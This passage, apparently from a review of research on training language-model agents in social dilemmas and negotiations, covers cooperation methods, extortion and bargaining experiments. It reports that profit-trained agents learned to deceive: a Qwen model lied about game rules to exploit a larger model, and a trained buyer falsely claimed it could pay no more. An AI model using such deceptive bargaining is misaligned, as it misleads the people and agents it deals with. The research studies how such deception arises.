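For comparison, two greedy agents get 82.5 each in Split No-Comm, and the best possible average is 127.5. A cooperator that never retaliates gets only 68.3 against a greedy partner, while the partner gets 141.7.

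The agents lose very little to greedy partners. In Trust-and-Split, an agent that cooperated like a summed-reward agent in the first round and was greedy in the other nine would average 26.5, and its partner 29.8. The measured scores are almost exactly the same, which suggests that the agents stop cooperating with a greedy partner after one round.

In each splitting game, two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, so the averages combine two quite different results. If those two runs scored 27.5 in self-play in Trust-and-Split, the other six must have averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. The greedy runs may also explain why the agents seem to exploit cooperators in that game. If those two runs scored 50.6 to 17.5 against cooperators, as ordinary greedy agents do, the other six were about level with their partners, at 43 to 44 points each. In Split No-Comm, the same correction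 still leaves the other six ahead by about 131 to 114, so in that game the successful agents did take advantage of partners that never retaliate.

Piche and colleagues trace the failed runs to a technical fault. The probabilities the training code calculated for the model's words drifted from those the model had used to generate them, which spoiled the updates. The model's language then deteriorated, and its answers often broke the required format.

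To find out which parts of the method matter, they removed parts one at a time and ran the training three times for each removal. One part is a buffer of older versions of the agent, which serve as its partner in half of the training games.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No older versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
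| No comparison within groups of games | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the Advantage Alignment term, every run became greedy. The other two parts each mattered in only one game. Without older partners, the agents returned to greedy play in Split No-Comm. The within-group comparison mattered in Trust-and-Split, where hidden hands and free conversation make the scores noisier.

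Naive training produced greedy agents in three model families, but Advantage Alignment has worked only with Qwen-2.5. When Piche and colleagues tried it on Olmo3 7B with the same prompt and settings, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed answers. They hadn't tuned the settings for Olmo3, whereas for Qwen they had chosen a different $\beta$ for each game. If $\beta$ is too small, the agents become greedy. If it is too large, they can increase the extra term by doing badly themselves, since the product of two negative numbers is positive.

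Prompting isn't an adequate substitute for this training. An untrained model told to play tit for tat did so in the prisoner's dilemma, but it didn't cooperate as robustly as trained models did in the splitting games.

### Training against a frozen partner

In another experiment, Piche and colleagues trained a selfish Qwen-2.5-7B against a single partner whose weights stayed fixed. The first partner was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, at its low reasoning setting. After about 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split, the small model began to exploit the large one, and the gap between them kept growing.

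It did this partly by lying about the rules. With scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that its partner should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims and used its reasoning for arithmetic instead of checking them. A single run against GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, produced the same trick after about 150 steps. The greedy agents from self-play had been honest about their hands, but a lie would have gained them nothing, since their partners asked for every coin regardless. Deception appeared when the partner's requests depended on what it was told. (Training only one side of a price negotiation also moves the price in that side's favour, as *Used Car Salesbots* (2026) found.)

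With the same objective and training method as before, the selfish learner could not exploit a frozen Advantage Alignment agent and learned to cooperate. Both partners' weights were fixed, but the Advantage Alignment agent changed its moves in response to greed, so cooperation earned the learner the most reward. In Chawla and colleagues' experiment, a selfish learner also learned to compromise with a selfish partner, but there the partner refused bad deals. No agent can refuse a deal in Trust-and-Split, so an agent's only defence against a greedy partner is to ask for more itself.

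A partner can have this effect while it is still learning. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, designed an agent that needs no access to its partner's rewards. It learns to predict how its partner will respond to each possible move. To estimate what the partner gains, it takes its own estimate of long-run payoffs and swaps the roles, as if it were making the partner's move and the partner were making its own:

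$$Q^{C}(a_{\text{own}}, a_{\text{partner}}) = Q(a_{\text{own}}, a_{\text{partner}}) + \alpha\, Q(\hat{a}_{\text{partner}}, a_{\text{own}})$$

Here $\hat{a}_{\text{partner}}$ is the predicted response. A policy that maximises this sum is cooperative, and one that maximises the same expression with a minus sign in place of the plus deliberately harms the partner. The agent learns both policies and switches between them according to how its partner behaves. In repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma, the agent led standard learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected, whether it was frozen or learning alongside them.

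This works if the game has the same logic for both players, even if the numbers differ. When the two sides of a bargain want different items, an agent that values its partner's gains by its own preferences could easily misjudge what counts as a concession.

### Shaping a partner in order to exploit it

Opponent shaping doesn't always lead to cooperation. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) paired a shaper with a naive learner, both based on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The naive learner updated its weights after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper saw a running count of past moves and updated only after five episodes, so its reward included the effects of its behaviour on the partner's learning during those episodes.

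| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper and naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 and 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 and 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner ended up scoring almost nothing, although it could have guaranteed at least 1 point per round by always defecting. The shaper first cut back its cooperation, then held it steady long enough to keep the naive learner cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to zero. By then the naive learner probably defected so rarely that it had little chance to learn that defecting would earn it more points.

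The Chicken game is hold-or-concede with a loss of 5 points each if both hold. The average of 2.00 for two naive learners is misleading, because every run ended with 3 points for one and 1 for the other. To check whether the shaper's extra information explained its success, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave similar information to one of two naive learners. That learner won 80% of runs. But when they changed only the labels for its partner's moves, which altered how the partner played at the start, the learner with the extra information lost every run. The starting point therefore decided which naive learner won, as in hold-or-concede, whereas the shaper won from every starting point they tried.

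They also tested a prosocial shaper, whose reward was the sum of both payoffs. Like the sum-trained learner in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, it ended up cooperating while its selfish partner defected.

A different prosocial reward worked much better. The researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and otherwise rewarded it only for its own payoffs. All runs reached mutual cooperation, and the naive learner averaged 2.86. Under this reward, a shaper whose partner defects gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it still has a reason to retaliate. An agent may therefore produce more cooperation if its reward favours joint cooperation without making it indifferent to being exploited.

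### When two extorters meet

Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper faced a partner that didn't try to shape it in return. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains how cooperation can arise when both agents try to shape each other. A learning-aware agent extorts a naive one, but when two learning-aware agents meet, their attempts to extort each other make both more cooperative.

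In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) reproduced this with ordinary selfish training. They used small recurrent networks, not language models, in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and its partner gets −1. Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's own score by 1 and raises its partner's by 2.

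Suppose an extorter cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. Each time the partner cooperates, it loses 1 point and gains 1.2 points on average in the next round, so it does best by always cooperating. The partner then averages 0.2 points per round and the extorter averages 1.4.

Weis and colleagues first trained an agent against a wide range of simple partners, each with fixed probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome. The agent learned to identify its type of partner within a single game and adopt the best response. This is called in-context learning because the network adapts through its memory of the game, without changing its weights.

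Next they froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the adaptive one by making it worthwhile to cooperate on unfair terms. Finally, they trained two of these extorters against each other, and both became more cooperative. The example above suggests why. If both follow the 60% rule, each can gain by cooperating a little more, since every extra act of cooperation gives up 1 point and brings back at least 1.2. Training therefore makes both agents cooperate more often, even though each is still rewarded only for its own payoff.

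The last step was less reliable with A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, than with Weis and colleagues' method, which also learns to predict how the game will continue. The A2C extorters moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they fell back into mutual defection.

### Why the partners had to vary

In a single training run, Weis and colleagues had learning agents play half their games with each other and half with randomly chosen simple partners, without telling them which kind of partner they faced. With both algorithms, the learning agents ended up cooperating with each other. Without the simple partners, they ended up defecting against each other.

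The simple partners matter because an agent that meets many kinds of partner has to adapt to how each one behaves. Another learner can then influence it, which gives that learner a reason to cooperate conditionally. An agent that always faces the same kind of partner has no need to adapt, and if both agents defect whatever happens, neither can gain by being generous.

However, a variety of partners wasn't enough to prevent mutual defection. It returned in a second test that kept the simple partners but told each agent at the start of the game who its partner was. The agents no longer had to learn from their partner's behaviour, so they could learn one response for each simple partner and always defect against other learners. Identifying partners had a different effect in Cao and colleagues' experiment, where it helped a selfish agent take more from prosocial partners.

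Weis and colleagues expect their result to extend to language models, which also adapt to what happens in a conversation. But the models that Piche and colleagues trained to maximise their own points could presumably adapt this way from the start, and still became greedy when they practised only against themselves. Adding older versions of the model as partners made no difference without the Advantage Alignment term. Earlier copies of a model that is becoming greedy may be too similar to provide the variety that Weis and colleagues' simple partners did.

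## Language-model buyers and sellers trained to haggle

A buyer and a seller play different roles, unlike the two sides in the games that Piche and colleagues used, and training can favour one role even if both sides get equivalent rewards. In *Used Car Salesbots*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B as a buyer, as a seller and in both roles at once. They always rewarded each side for its own profit, so all the agents are selfish.

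### A kilogram of rice

A reservation price is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. In one game, the buyer's reservation price for a kilogram of white rice was $2.58 and the seller's was $2.08. If bargaining fails, each side can trade on the open market at its own reservation price, so neither gains anything.

In every round, both sides send a message and an offer at the same time. They trade if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, and the price is halfway between the two.

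| Round | Buyer's bid | Seller's ask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.30 | $2.65 | No deal |
| 2 | $2.45 | $2.42 | Deal at $2.435 |

To compare items with different prices, Miceli-Barone and colleagues express the price $p$ as a share of the surplus, the gap between the seller's reservation price $v_S$ and the buyer's $v_B$:

$$\hat p = \frac{p - v_S}{v_B - v_S}$$

This share is the seller's utility, and the buyer's utility is $1 - \hat p$. The rice sold at $\hat p = 0.71$, so the seller gained about 71% of the 50 cents available. An equal split, at $\hat p = 0.5$, would have required a price of $2.33, which is also the price that maximizes Nash welfare.

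But the rules don't push selfish agents towards an equal split. Suppose there is one round left and both sides offer $2.50. If the buyer bids less, it loses the deal, and if it bids more, it pays more. Likewise, the seller loses the deal if it asks for more and earns less if it asks for less. The same holds for every price between $2.08 and $2.58, so each is an equilibrium.

The rules don't favour either role. Neither side moves first. The researchers draw the seller's reservation price from the lower half of an item's price range and the buyer's from the upper half, so a profitable deal is always possible.

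### Untrained models and private information

The researchers varied whether both sides, only the seller, only the buyer, or neither knew the other's reservation price. An uninformed side knew only the range the other's price came from.

Five untrained models each played against itself first. All five averaged a utility of about 0.5, which the paper describes as the fair-split point. But this average covers both roles, and the two utilities in any deal add up to 1, so a model that closes nearly every deal will average about 0.5 even if one side takes everything.

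Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that when only one side was informed, the uninformed side captured most of the surplus, the opposite of what standard theory predicts. For example, they list the rice game as one in which only the buyer knew the seller's reservation price, yet the seller got the larger share.

Their explanation is that informed agents make claims that aren't credible enough to move the price, while an uninformed agent's opening offer rests on no claim and so attracts less scrutiny. But elsewhere in the paper they describe trusting, uninformed agents conceding too much, which would move prices the other way. The cause of this surprising result therefore isn't settled.

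GPT-5.2, one of the five models, also rated the agents' honesty from 0, for an outright lie about one's reservation price, to 4, for helping the other side at one's own expense. A score of 1 meant misleading claims that weren't technically lies. Informed agents facing uninformed ones averaged just above 1, so they were already fairly dishonest before any training on profit.

### Training one side

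The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B in one role while an untrained copy played the other. The reward was the trained side's utility, or 0 if there was no deal. The buyer trained in games where only it knew the seller's reservation price, and the seller trained in games where only it knew the buyer's. They trained each role with two algorithms, GRPO and a variant called CISPO, which limits large updates differently.

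The table gives the changes from the untrained model under the information condition used in training.

| Trained side | Algorithm | Price | Trained side's utility | Trained side's honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

Prices moved in favour of whichever side had trained, by between a third and a half of the surplus. The seller trained with CISPO raised its prices more than the one trained with GRPO but gained less utility, because its deal rate fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 13 for the GRPO seller.

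On average, the CISPO seller's deals closed at 1.025, slightly above the buyer's reservation price. The buyer's average utility fell from 0.63 to −0.03, so it would have done better to buy on the market. Under the midpoint rule, the price cannot exceed the buyer's own bid, so the untrained buyer was bidding more than the item was worth to it. The seller's reward keeps rising above 1 as the price passes the buyer's limit, so training encourages the seller to push for such deals.

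The seller's tactics worked less well when it didn't know the buyer's reservation price. When neither side knew the other's, prices in completed deals rose by almost half the surplus with both algorithms, but the seller's utility fell by 0.10 with GRPO and 0.28 with CISPO. The seller was presumably asking for more than many buyers could pay.

### Training both sides

The third version used selfish self-play. A single set of trained weights played both buyer and seller, and each side was still rewarded only for its own profit. All four information conditions were equally common.

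Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested the resulting model in each role against an untrained partner and then against itself. The table gives the change in price, first for GRPO and then for CISPO.

| Who is trained | Both informed | Only seller informed | Only buyer informed | Neither informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | −0.03, −0.06 | −0.08, −0.12 | −0.01, −0.05 | −0.05, −0.09 |
| Seller | +0.12, +0.11 | +0.09, +0.09 | +0.23, +0.24 | +0.18, +0.27 |
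| Both | +0.07, +0.06 | +0.01, −0.04 | +0.19, +0.22 | +0.15, +0.23 |

The model learned to push prices down as a buyer and up as a seller, but it pushed harder as a seller. When it played both sides, prices rose in every condition except the one where only the seller was informed. There, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The bottom row is close to the sum of the two rows above it. With GRPO and neither side informed, for example, the trained buyer lowers the price by 0.05 and the trained seller raises it by 0.18. Together these give a rise of 0.13, close to the measured rise of 0.15. The tilt is therefore already present when each trained side plays against an untrained partner, and doesn't depend on a special interaction between the two trained sides.

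The buyer that trained alongside a learning seller also gained much less from the untrained seller than the buyer that had trained against that seller. It lowered prices by at most 0.12, while the other buyer lowered them by between 0.12 and 0.46 in every condition. The experiments used different training conditions and settings, so the price reductions aren't strictly comparable, but the gap fits the idea that a fixed partner is easier to exploit.

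Fewer negotiations ended in a deal after joint training. The two utilities in a deal always add up to 1, so total welfare falls only when fewer negotiations end in a deal, and it fell by up to 0.14. In the detailed results, a loss of that size occurred when a trained seller faced an untrained buyer, and the loss was 0.08 when both were trained. With CISPO and only the buyer informed, total welfare in self-play fell from 0.90 to 0.83, with the seller gaining 0.15 and the buyer losing 0.22.

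### What the honesty ratings measure

When neither side was informed, joint training also reduced the seller's honesty more than the buyer's. In self-play, the seller's honesty rating fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO. The buyer's didn't change significantly with GRPO and fell by 0.12 with CISPO. The buyer also became more trusting, by about 0.15 on a similar scale.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that rewarding profit is enough to produce deception, but their own example raises a doubt about the ratings. They compare two negotiations over a bag of salt worth $6.17 to the buyer and $4.52 to the seller. In the first round, the untrained seller offered "a fair price" and asked for $5.50. The jointly trained seller said it wanted a fair price that benefited both sides and asked for $7.00. The untrained seller closed at $5.84. The jointly trained seller closed at $6.50, which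 left the buyer 33 cents worse off than the market would have.

The judge gave the untrained seller 2 out of 4 and the trained one 0, the score for an outright lie about its reservation price. Neither seller mentioned that price in its first message, although the trained one may have done so in the second round. The researchers note that the language stayed bland while the offers became extreme. The judge may therefore have given lower honesty scores partly because the offers were greedy.

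Before each update, the researchers replaced each reward with its rank among 16 attempts at the same negotiation. Without this step, the CISPO buyer's honesty fell by 0.18 instead of 0.36, though its effect on prices was nearly as large. The GRPO buyer's honesty still fell by 0.30, while its untrained partner's ratings didn't change significantly. This GRPO result is the strongest evidence that training on profit changed how the buyer talked as well as how it bid.

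### Why the seller might gain more

In the mixed pairs of earlier experiments, only one agent's objective included its partner's reward. Here the buyer and seller share the same weights and have the same objective, with the sign of the price reversed. The information conditions and the ranges of reservation prices are also symmetric, so the tilt can't come from a difference in objectives or from turn order. The remaining explanations are chance and the role, meaning everything the model associates with the words "buyer" and "seller" and the personas in its prompt.

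Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that both jointly trained models favour the seller, but don't explain why. Chance is hard to rule out because they report only one such model per algorithm. In the hold-or-concede game, identical learners end up with unequal shares depending on where they start. If each training run were equally likely to favour the buyer or the seller, both would favour the seller a quarter of the time.

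Language models may also be biased before they are trained to haggle. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), 12 of 13 models obtained more surplus as seller than as buyer. The paper offers two explanations, both of which fit the data. Models may expect sellers to ask high more strongly than they expect buyers to offer low, or the price limits may leave sellers more room for extreme opening offers.

In the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran between untrained models, the seller also usually took the larger share. The seller got 67.7% of the surplus when OpenAI's o3 played itself and 51.5% when DeepSeek-V3 did. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the advantage to the seller posting the first price. That can't explain the seller's advantage in *Used Car Salesbots*, where both sides make their offers simultaneously.

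Buyers did better in other experiments. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), buyers won 53% of 1,737 rounds and sellers 41%. In the supply-contract negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, buyers got 7 percentage points more of the surplus than theory predicts when they moved first, and nearly 10 points more when the seller moved first. So language models don't have a general advantage as sellers that training would simply amplify.

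More specifically, Qwen models may start out as weak buyers. In the salt example, the untrained buyer opened by bidding its full reservation price. If a model concedes more readily as a buyer at the start of joint training, it will learn that holding out works as a seller, as in hold-or-concede. But the untrained buyer got 63% of the surplus in games where only the seller was informed, so it wasn't weak in every setting. Repeating the training several times with neutral role names would help separate these explanations.

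### A buyer against a seller that can't learn

Liu and colleagues trained a larger buyer, Qwen3-30B, against a fixed copy of the same model. Their experiment shows in more detail how a selfish bargainer changes during training. It used 802 Amazon products, each with a private budget $B$ for the buyer and a private cost $C$ for the seller. The two sides took turns, and the buyer could send at most six messages. A deal at price $P$ earned the buyer

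$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}$$

and no deal earned 0. If the buyer offered more than its budget or broke the required format, the negotiation ended with a reward of −1. For some products the cost exceeded the budget, so the buyer also had to learn when to walk away.

The seller was "regulated", meaning the program intercepted any reply that would have sold the product below cost. This kept the buyer from profiting from a seller's miscalculation.

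Each training step, or iteration, used 512 negotiations. Liu and colleagues divide the 60 iterations into four phases.

| Iterations | Buyer's opening offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Falls steeply from close to its budget | The buyer learns that lower prices earn more |
| 12–20 | Reaches its first low point | The seller keeps refusing, and the deal rate is the lowest of the whole run |
| 20–30 | Rises slightly | Deals recover |
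| 30–60 | Falls again | The deal rate stays at about 90% |

The average reward levelled off during the deadlock because a few very good deals made up for many failures. The buyer later backed down because a smaller demand can earn more on average if it succeeds more often. For example, demanding 90% of the surplus and succeeding a quarter of the time would earn an average of 22.5% of the surplus, while demanding 60% and succeeding four times out of five would earn 48%. Only the buyer could adapt, like the selfish learner that Chawla and colleagues trained against a stubborn partner.

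On 128 products held back for testing, training raised the deal rate from 73% to 92% and the buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals from 24% to 84%. The average reward rose from 0.01 to 0.77. GPT-5.4, used as an untrained buyer with high reasoning effort, closed as many deals but averaged a reward of 0.40.

One test product was a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50, heard a counteroffer of $60, and then said that $56 was its maximum. The seller accepted, leaving the buyer with no gain. The trained buyer offered $10, $25 and finally $30, saying "I can go no higher." It got the cologne at that price and kept 79% of the surplus.

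That last claim was false, since the buyer had another $26 to spend. Liu and colleagues call such tactics persuasion and credit them for the fourth phase, in which the buyer made lower offers without losing deals. They note that negotiations also grew longer in this phase. But for products where a deal was possible, the number of turns settled below its earlier peak, so it isn't clear that longer arguments closed the deals. The buyer might have done as well by naming the same prices without justification, but they didn't test this.

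Training against a fixed partner doesn't always produce such a tough buyer. Bergemann and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate negotiations between stronger models, which raised its share as a buyer against GPT-4.1 from 22% to 41%. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then lowered it to 20%. Their reward favoured closing deals even on poor terms, and up to 1.5 of its 2.5 points came from valid formatting and consistent offers. Liu and colleagues' reward depended much more directly on the price.

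### What a fixed partner leaves untested

Bergemann and colleagues give two main reasons for keeping the partner fixed. The learner doesn't have to adapt to a partner that is also changing, and the two agents can't reinforce each other's bad habits. They also warn that a model may learn to exploit one particular opponent, and suggest training against several models or earlier versions of itself.

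Liu and colleagues checked for this by testing their trained buyer against GPT-5.4 as the seller. The buyer's reward fell from 0.77 to 0.41 and its deal rate from 92% to 75%. Its reward was still more than twice that of a GPT-5.4 buyer facing the same seller, so some of what it learned carries over to other models. Against a seller prompted to refuse almost every offer, the trained buyer reached a deal in 40% of negotiations and earned 0.12, while the untrained buyer reached a deal in less than 1%.

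Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, found a clearer case of a model adapting to its training partners. They trained sellers to negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms against two fixed GPT buyers, then tested them against a newer GPT model and Claude Sonnet 5. A small seller trained at ten times the usual learning rate improved its average score by 0.05, but it scored 0.175 higher against the newer GPT model than against Claude. The gap for the other sellers of that size was 0.03 to 0.08.

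Their larger sellers also learned to open aggressively. After training at three times the usual rate, the largest seller named specific terms in its first message in 99.7% of negotiations, which the untrained sellers rarely did. If the buyer had accepted these opening terms, the seller would have scored 0.76 on average, about 0.13 more than it scored in the deals it reached. Like Liu and colleagues' buyer, it had learned to open with terms more favorable to itself than those it later agreed to.

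All of these tests vary the partner's identity or personality, but the partner never learns. A seller that met Liu and colleagues' buyer thousands of times might learn to ignore a $10 opening offer, or to doubt that $30 was really the limit. The deadlock could then last longer, or the seller could be the one to concede. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to a seller that negotiates with several buyers at once, but again only one side learns, in this case the seller.

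Miceli-Barone and colleagues did let both sides learn, but they don't report what happens when the separately trained buyer and seller negotiate with each other. Each had practised with an untrained partner that gave up a large part of the surplus. If neither gives up that much to the other, they could fail to agree as often as the selfish strangers in the contract game.

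## Choosing an objective for one's own learner

In the experiments so far, researchers assigned the objectives. A company that sends out a negotiating agent would choose the agent's objective itself, presumably to earn as much as possible for the company. This choice is strategic because it affects what the other side's agent learns. One choice can also affect many deals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* points out that automated procurement reaches suppliers a firm couldn't afford to bargain with one by one, so an agent's errors multiply along with its gains. It also cites a 2025 experiment by Imas and colleagues in which delegated deals still varied substantially depending on who delegated them.

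### Reporting to a learning agent

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, model the owner's choice of objective as a report. Each user enters private parameters, such as a production cost or the value of an advertising slot, into a software agent. The agents then play the same game many times, each trying to maximise its user's payoff as calculated from the reported parameters. The user's actual payoff depends on the true parameters, so a false report gives the agent a training objective that differs from that payoff. In choosing what to report, the users play a game of their own, which Kolumbus and Nisan call a meta-game.

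Their agents minimise regret. If an agent plays $a_t$ in round $t$ and the other agent plays $b_t$, its regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\,u(a, b_t) - u(a_t, b_t)\,\big]$$

An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout, given the moves the other agent made. If an agent earned 2,000 points over 1,000 rounds and the best fixed action would have earned 2,300, its regret is 300, or 0.3 per round. A regret-minimising algorithm brings the regret per round towards zero as the game goes on.

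Regret is calculated by taking the other agent's moves as given, although that agent would have responded differently to a different action. Regret minimisers are therefore as naive as naive multi-agent RL in this respect, and they never reward or punish each other. A user who anticipates the other agent's reaction can sometimes exploit that reaction by giving their own agent a false objective.

Kolumbus and Nisan mostly study games with only one coarse correlated equilibrium, a looser kind of equilibrium in which no player would gain on average by switching to a single fixed action. In these games, the average play of any two regret-minimising agents converges to that equilibrium. For games with several, Kolumbus and Nisan prove that some regret-minimising algorithms never settle, and even their long-run averages keep swinging between two equilibria. Hold-or-concede has several, so the theory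 can't predict who would win it. Neural networks trained by policy gradient also have no general guarantee of low regret.

### Two firms that under-report their costs

In the main example, two firms decide how much to produce. If they produce $q_1$ and $q_2$, the market price is $1 - q_1 - q_2$. Each unit costs ½ to make, so firm 1's profit is

$$u_1 = q_1\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - q_1 - q_2\right)$$

If the firms report costs of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to their agents, firm 1's agent ends up producing $(1 + x_2 - 2x_1)/3$ on average, and firm 2's agent $(1 + x_1 - 2x_2)/3$. If both firms report truthfully, each produces 1/6, the price is 2/3 and each firm earns 1/36.

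Now suppose firm 1 reports a cost of 3/8 while firm 2 reports its true cost. Firm 1's agent maximizes profit as if the reported cost were real, and produces 1/4. Firm 2's agent responds to this higher output by cutting its own to 1/8. The price falls to 5/8, which is 1/8 above the true cost, so firm 1 earns 1/32 and firm 2 earns 1/64. Firm 1 gains only because firm 2 produces less. If firm 2's agent had kept producing 1/6, the false report would have lowered firm 1's profit from 1/36 to about 1/42.

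Firm 2 has the same incentive to lie. In the equilibrium of the meta-game, both firms report 2/5, both agents produce 1/5 and each firm earns 1/50, less than if both had told the truth. Restricting the firms to these two reports gives the following table, with profits in units of 1/900:

| | Firm 2 reports ½ | Firm 2 reports 2/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 reports ½ | 25, 25 | 16, 28 |
| Firm 1 reports 2/5 | 28, 16 | 18, 18 |

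This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm does better by lying whatever the other does, and both end up worse off.

Unequal costs can change the result. If firm 1's true cost is 1/5 and firm 2's is still 1/2, firm 1 does best by reporting a cost of zero. Its agent then produces so much that firm 2's agent stops producing. Firm 1's profit rises from 0.134 to 0.15, and firm 2 loses its small profit.

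In other games, misreporting can help both users or make no difference. Kolumbus and Nisan describe a game in which one user has a dominant action, which is best whatever the other user does. That user gets 2 points when both tell the truth, but can get close to 3.5 by greatly overstating the value of one outcome of their other action. If the other user then misreports too, the two users' payoffs approach 3 and 4, and both do better than if they had both told the truth. In a variant of matching pennies, both users misreport in equilibrium and get the same payoffs as if they had told the truth.

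Lying can help even in games designed to reward honesty. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so a person bidding directly can do no better than to bid their true value. In a companion paper, Kolumbus and Nisan found that users of learning agents gain by misreporting their values in this auction. In a first-price auction, users prefer to report truthfully to their agents, whereas people bidding directly would bid below their true value.

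### Selfish and joint-profit learners

In Kolumbus and Nisan's paper, users can misstate a cost but can't tell their agents to give weight to the rival's profit. The following calculation, which isn't in the paper, keeps the same two firms but lets each owner choose between an agent that maximises its own firm's profit and a prosocial agent that maximises the sum of both firms' profits.

Joint profit depends only on total output $Q$ and equals $Q(\tfrac{1}{2} - Q)$, which peaks at 1/16 when $Q$ is 1/4. A joint-profit agent therefore tries to bring the total to 1/4, while a selfish agent chooses the output that maximises its own profit:

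$$q_{\text{prosocial}} = \tfrac{1}{4} - q_{\text{selfish}}, \qquad q_{\text{selfish}} = \tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,q_{\text{prosocial}}$$

Substituting one into the other shows that the prosocial agent's output halves each time the two agents respond to each other. It ends at zero, and the selfish agent produces the entire output of 1/4. The selfish agent's owner gets 1/16 and the prosocial agent's owner gets nothing, even though the prosocial agent has achieved the highest possible joint profit.

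Two prosocial agents also earn 1/16 between them. If they share it equally, the owners face this choice:

| | Owner 2 chooses selfish | Owner 2 chooses prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 chooses selfish | 1/36, 1/36 | 1/16, 0 |
| Owner 1 chooses prosocial | 0, 1/16 | 1/32, 1/32 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which both owners choose selfish agents and each get 1/36 instead of 1/32. But, as in hold-or-concede, nothing in the prosocial agents' objective makes them share equally. If they learn by following the gradient, they always adjust their outputs by the same amount, so whichever starts out producing more continues to. An owner whose agent gets less than four ninths of the joint profit would have been better off if both agents had been selfish.

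If an owner can put any weight $w$ on the rival's profit, including a negative one, the best weight against a selfish agent is −1 rather than the selfish 0. This trains the agent to maximise the difference between the two profits. Such an agent produces 1/4 whatever its rival does, and against a selfish rival its owner earns 1/32, the same as from reporting a cost of 3/8. But if both owners choose this weight, the price falls to ½ and neither makes a profit. Against an agent that always produces 1/4, an owner does better with a selfish agent, which earns 1/64. If the owners had only these two objectives to choose from, they would be playing a form of Chicken.

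If owners can choose any weight, the equilibrium is $w = -\tfrac{1}{3}$ for both. Each owner then earns 3/128, or 0.023, compared with 0.028 from two selfish agents. Owners in this market therefore have a reason to train mildly spiteful agents, even though they care only about profit.

### The contract game from the owners' side

We can build the same kind of table from the scores that Sunder and colleagues reported for their contract negotiators. When two selfish agents train together, an owner doesn't know in advance whether their own agent will be the stronger or the weaker one, so the table averages the two agents' scores, 0.54 and 0.69. It does the same for the two prosocial agents.

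| Own agent | Trained with a selfish partner | Trained with a prosocial partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.615 | 0.73 |
| Prosocial | 0.55 | 0.655 |

If the agents will negotiate with the partners they trained with, a selfish agent earns about 0.07 more on average than a prosocial one, whichever objective the other owner chooses. But two selfish agents average less than two prosocial ones, so this is also a prisoner's dilemma.

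The result is different when an agent meets a stranger. The next table compares SP and PS, the two agents from the mixed pair.

| Own agent | Against SS | Against PP |
|---|---|---|
| SP | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| PS | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The better choice here is a prosocial agent against the selfish stranger and a selfish agent against the prosocial one. This resembles Chicken, where the best reply to a driver who stays on course is to swerve. Against the selfish stranger, the selfish agent averages about 0.71 per deal and the prosocial agent about 0.54, but 41% of the selfish agent's games end without a deal.

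The ranking therefore depends on what the owner gets when a negotiation fails. If that were worth more than about 0.24 (just under 3 of the 12 possible points) instead of zero, SP would be the better choice against SS too.

The situation only partly resembles Chicken. The other owner does better with SS than with PP against both SP (0.48 to 0.45) and PS (0.70 to 0.51), so only one of the two owners has a reason to give way. PS had also trained with a selfish partner, unlike SP and PP. Those two scored within 0.02 of each other against SS, so most of the apparent benefit of a prosocial objective may come from the training partner.

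These numbers are weak evidence because each pairing was trained only once. The gap of 0.15 between the two SS agents is about twice the largest difference between a selfish and a prosocial choice in either table, so another run could easily change the payoffs enough to turn one game into the other.

### Binding oneself through an agent

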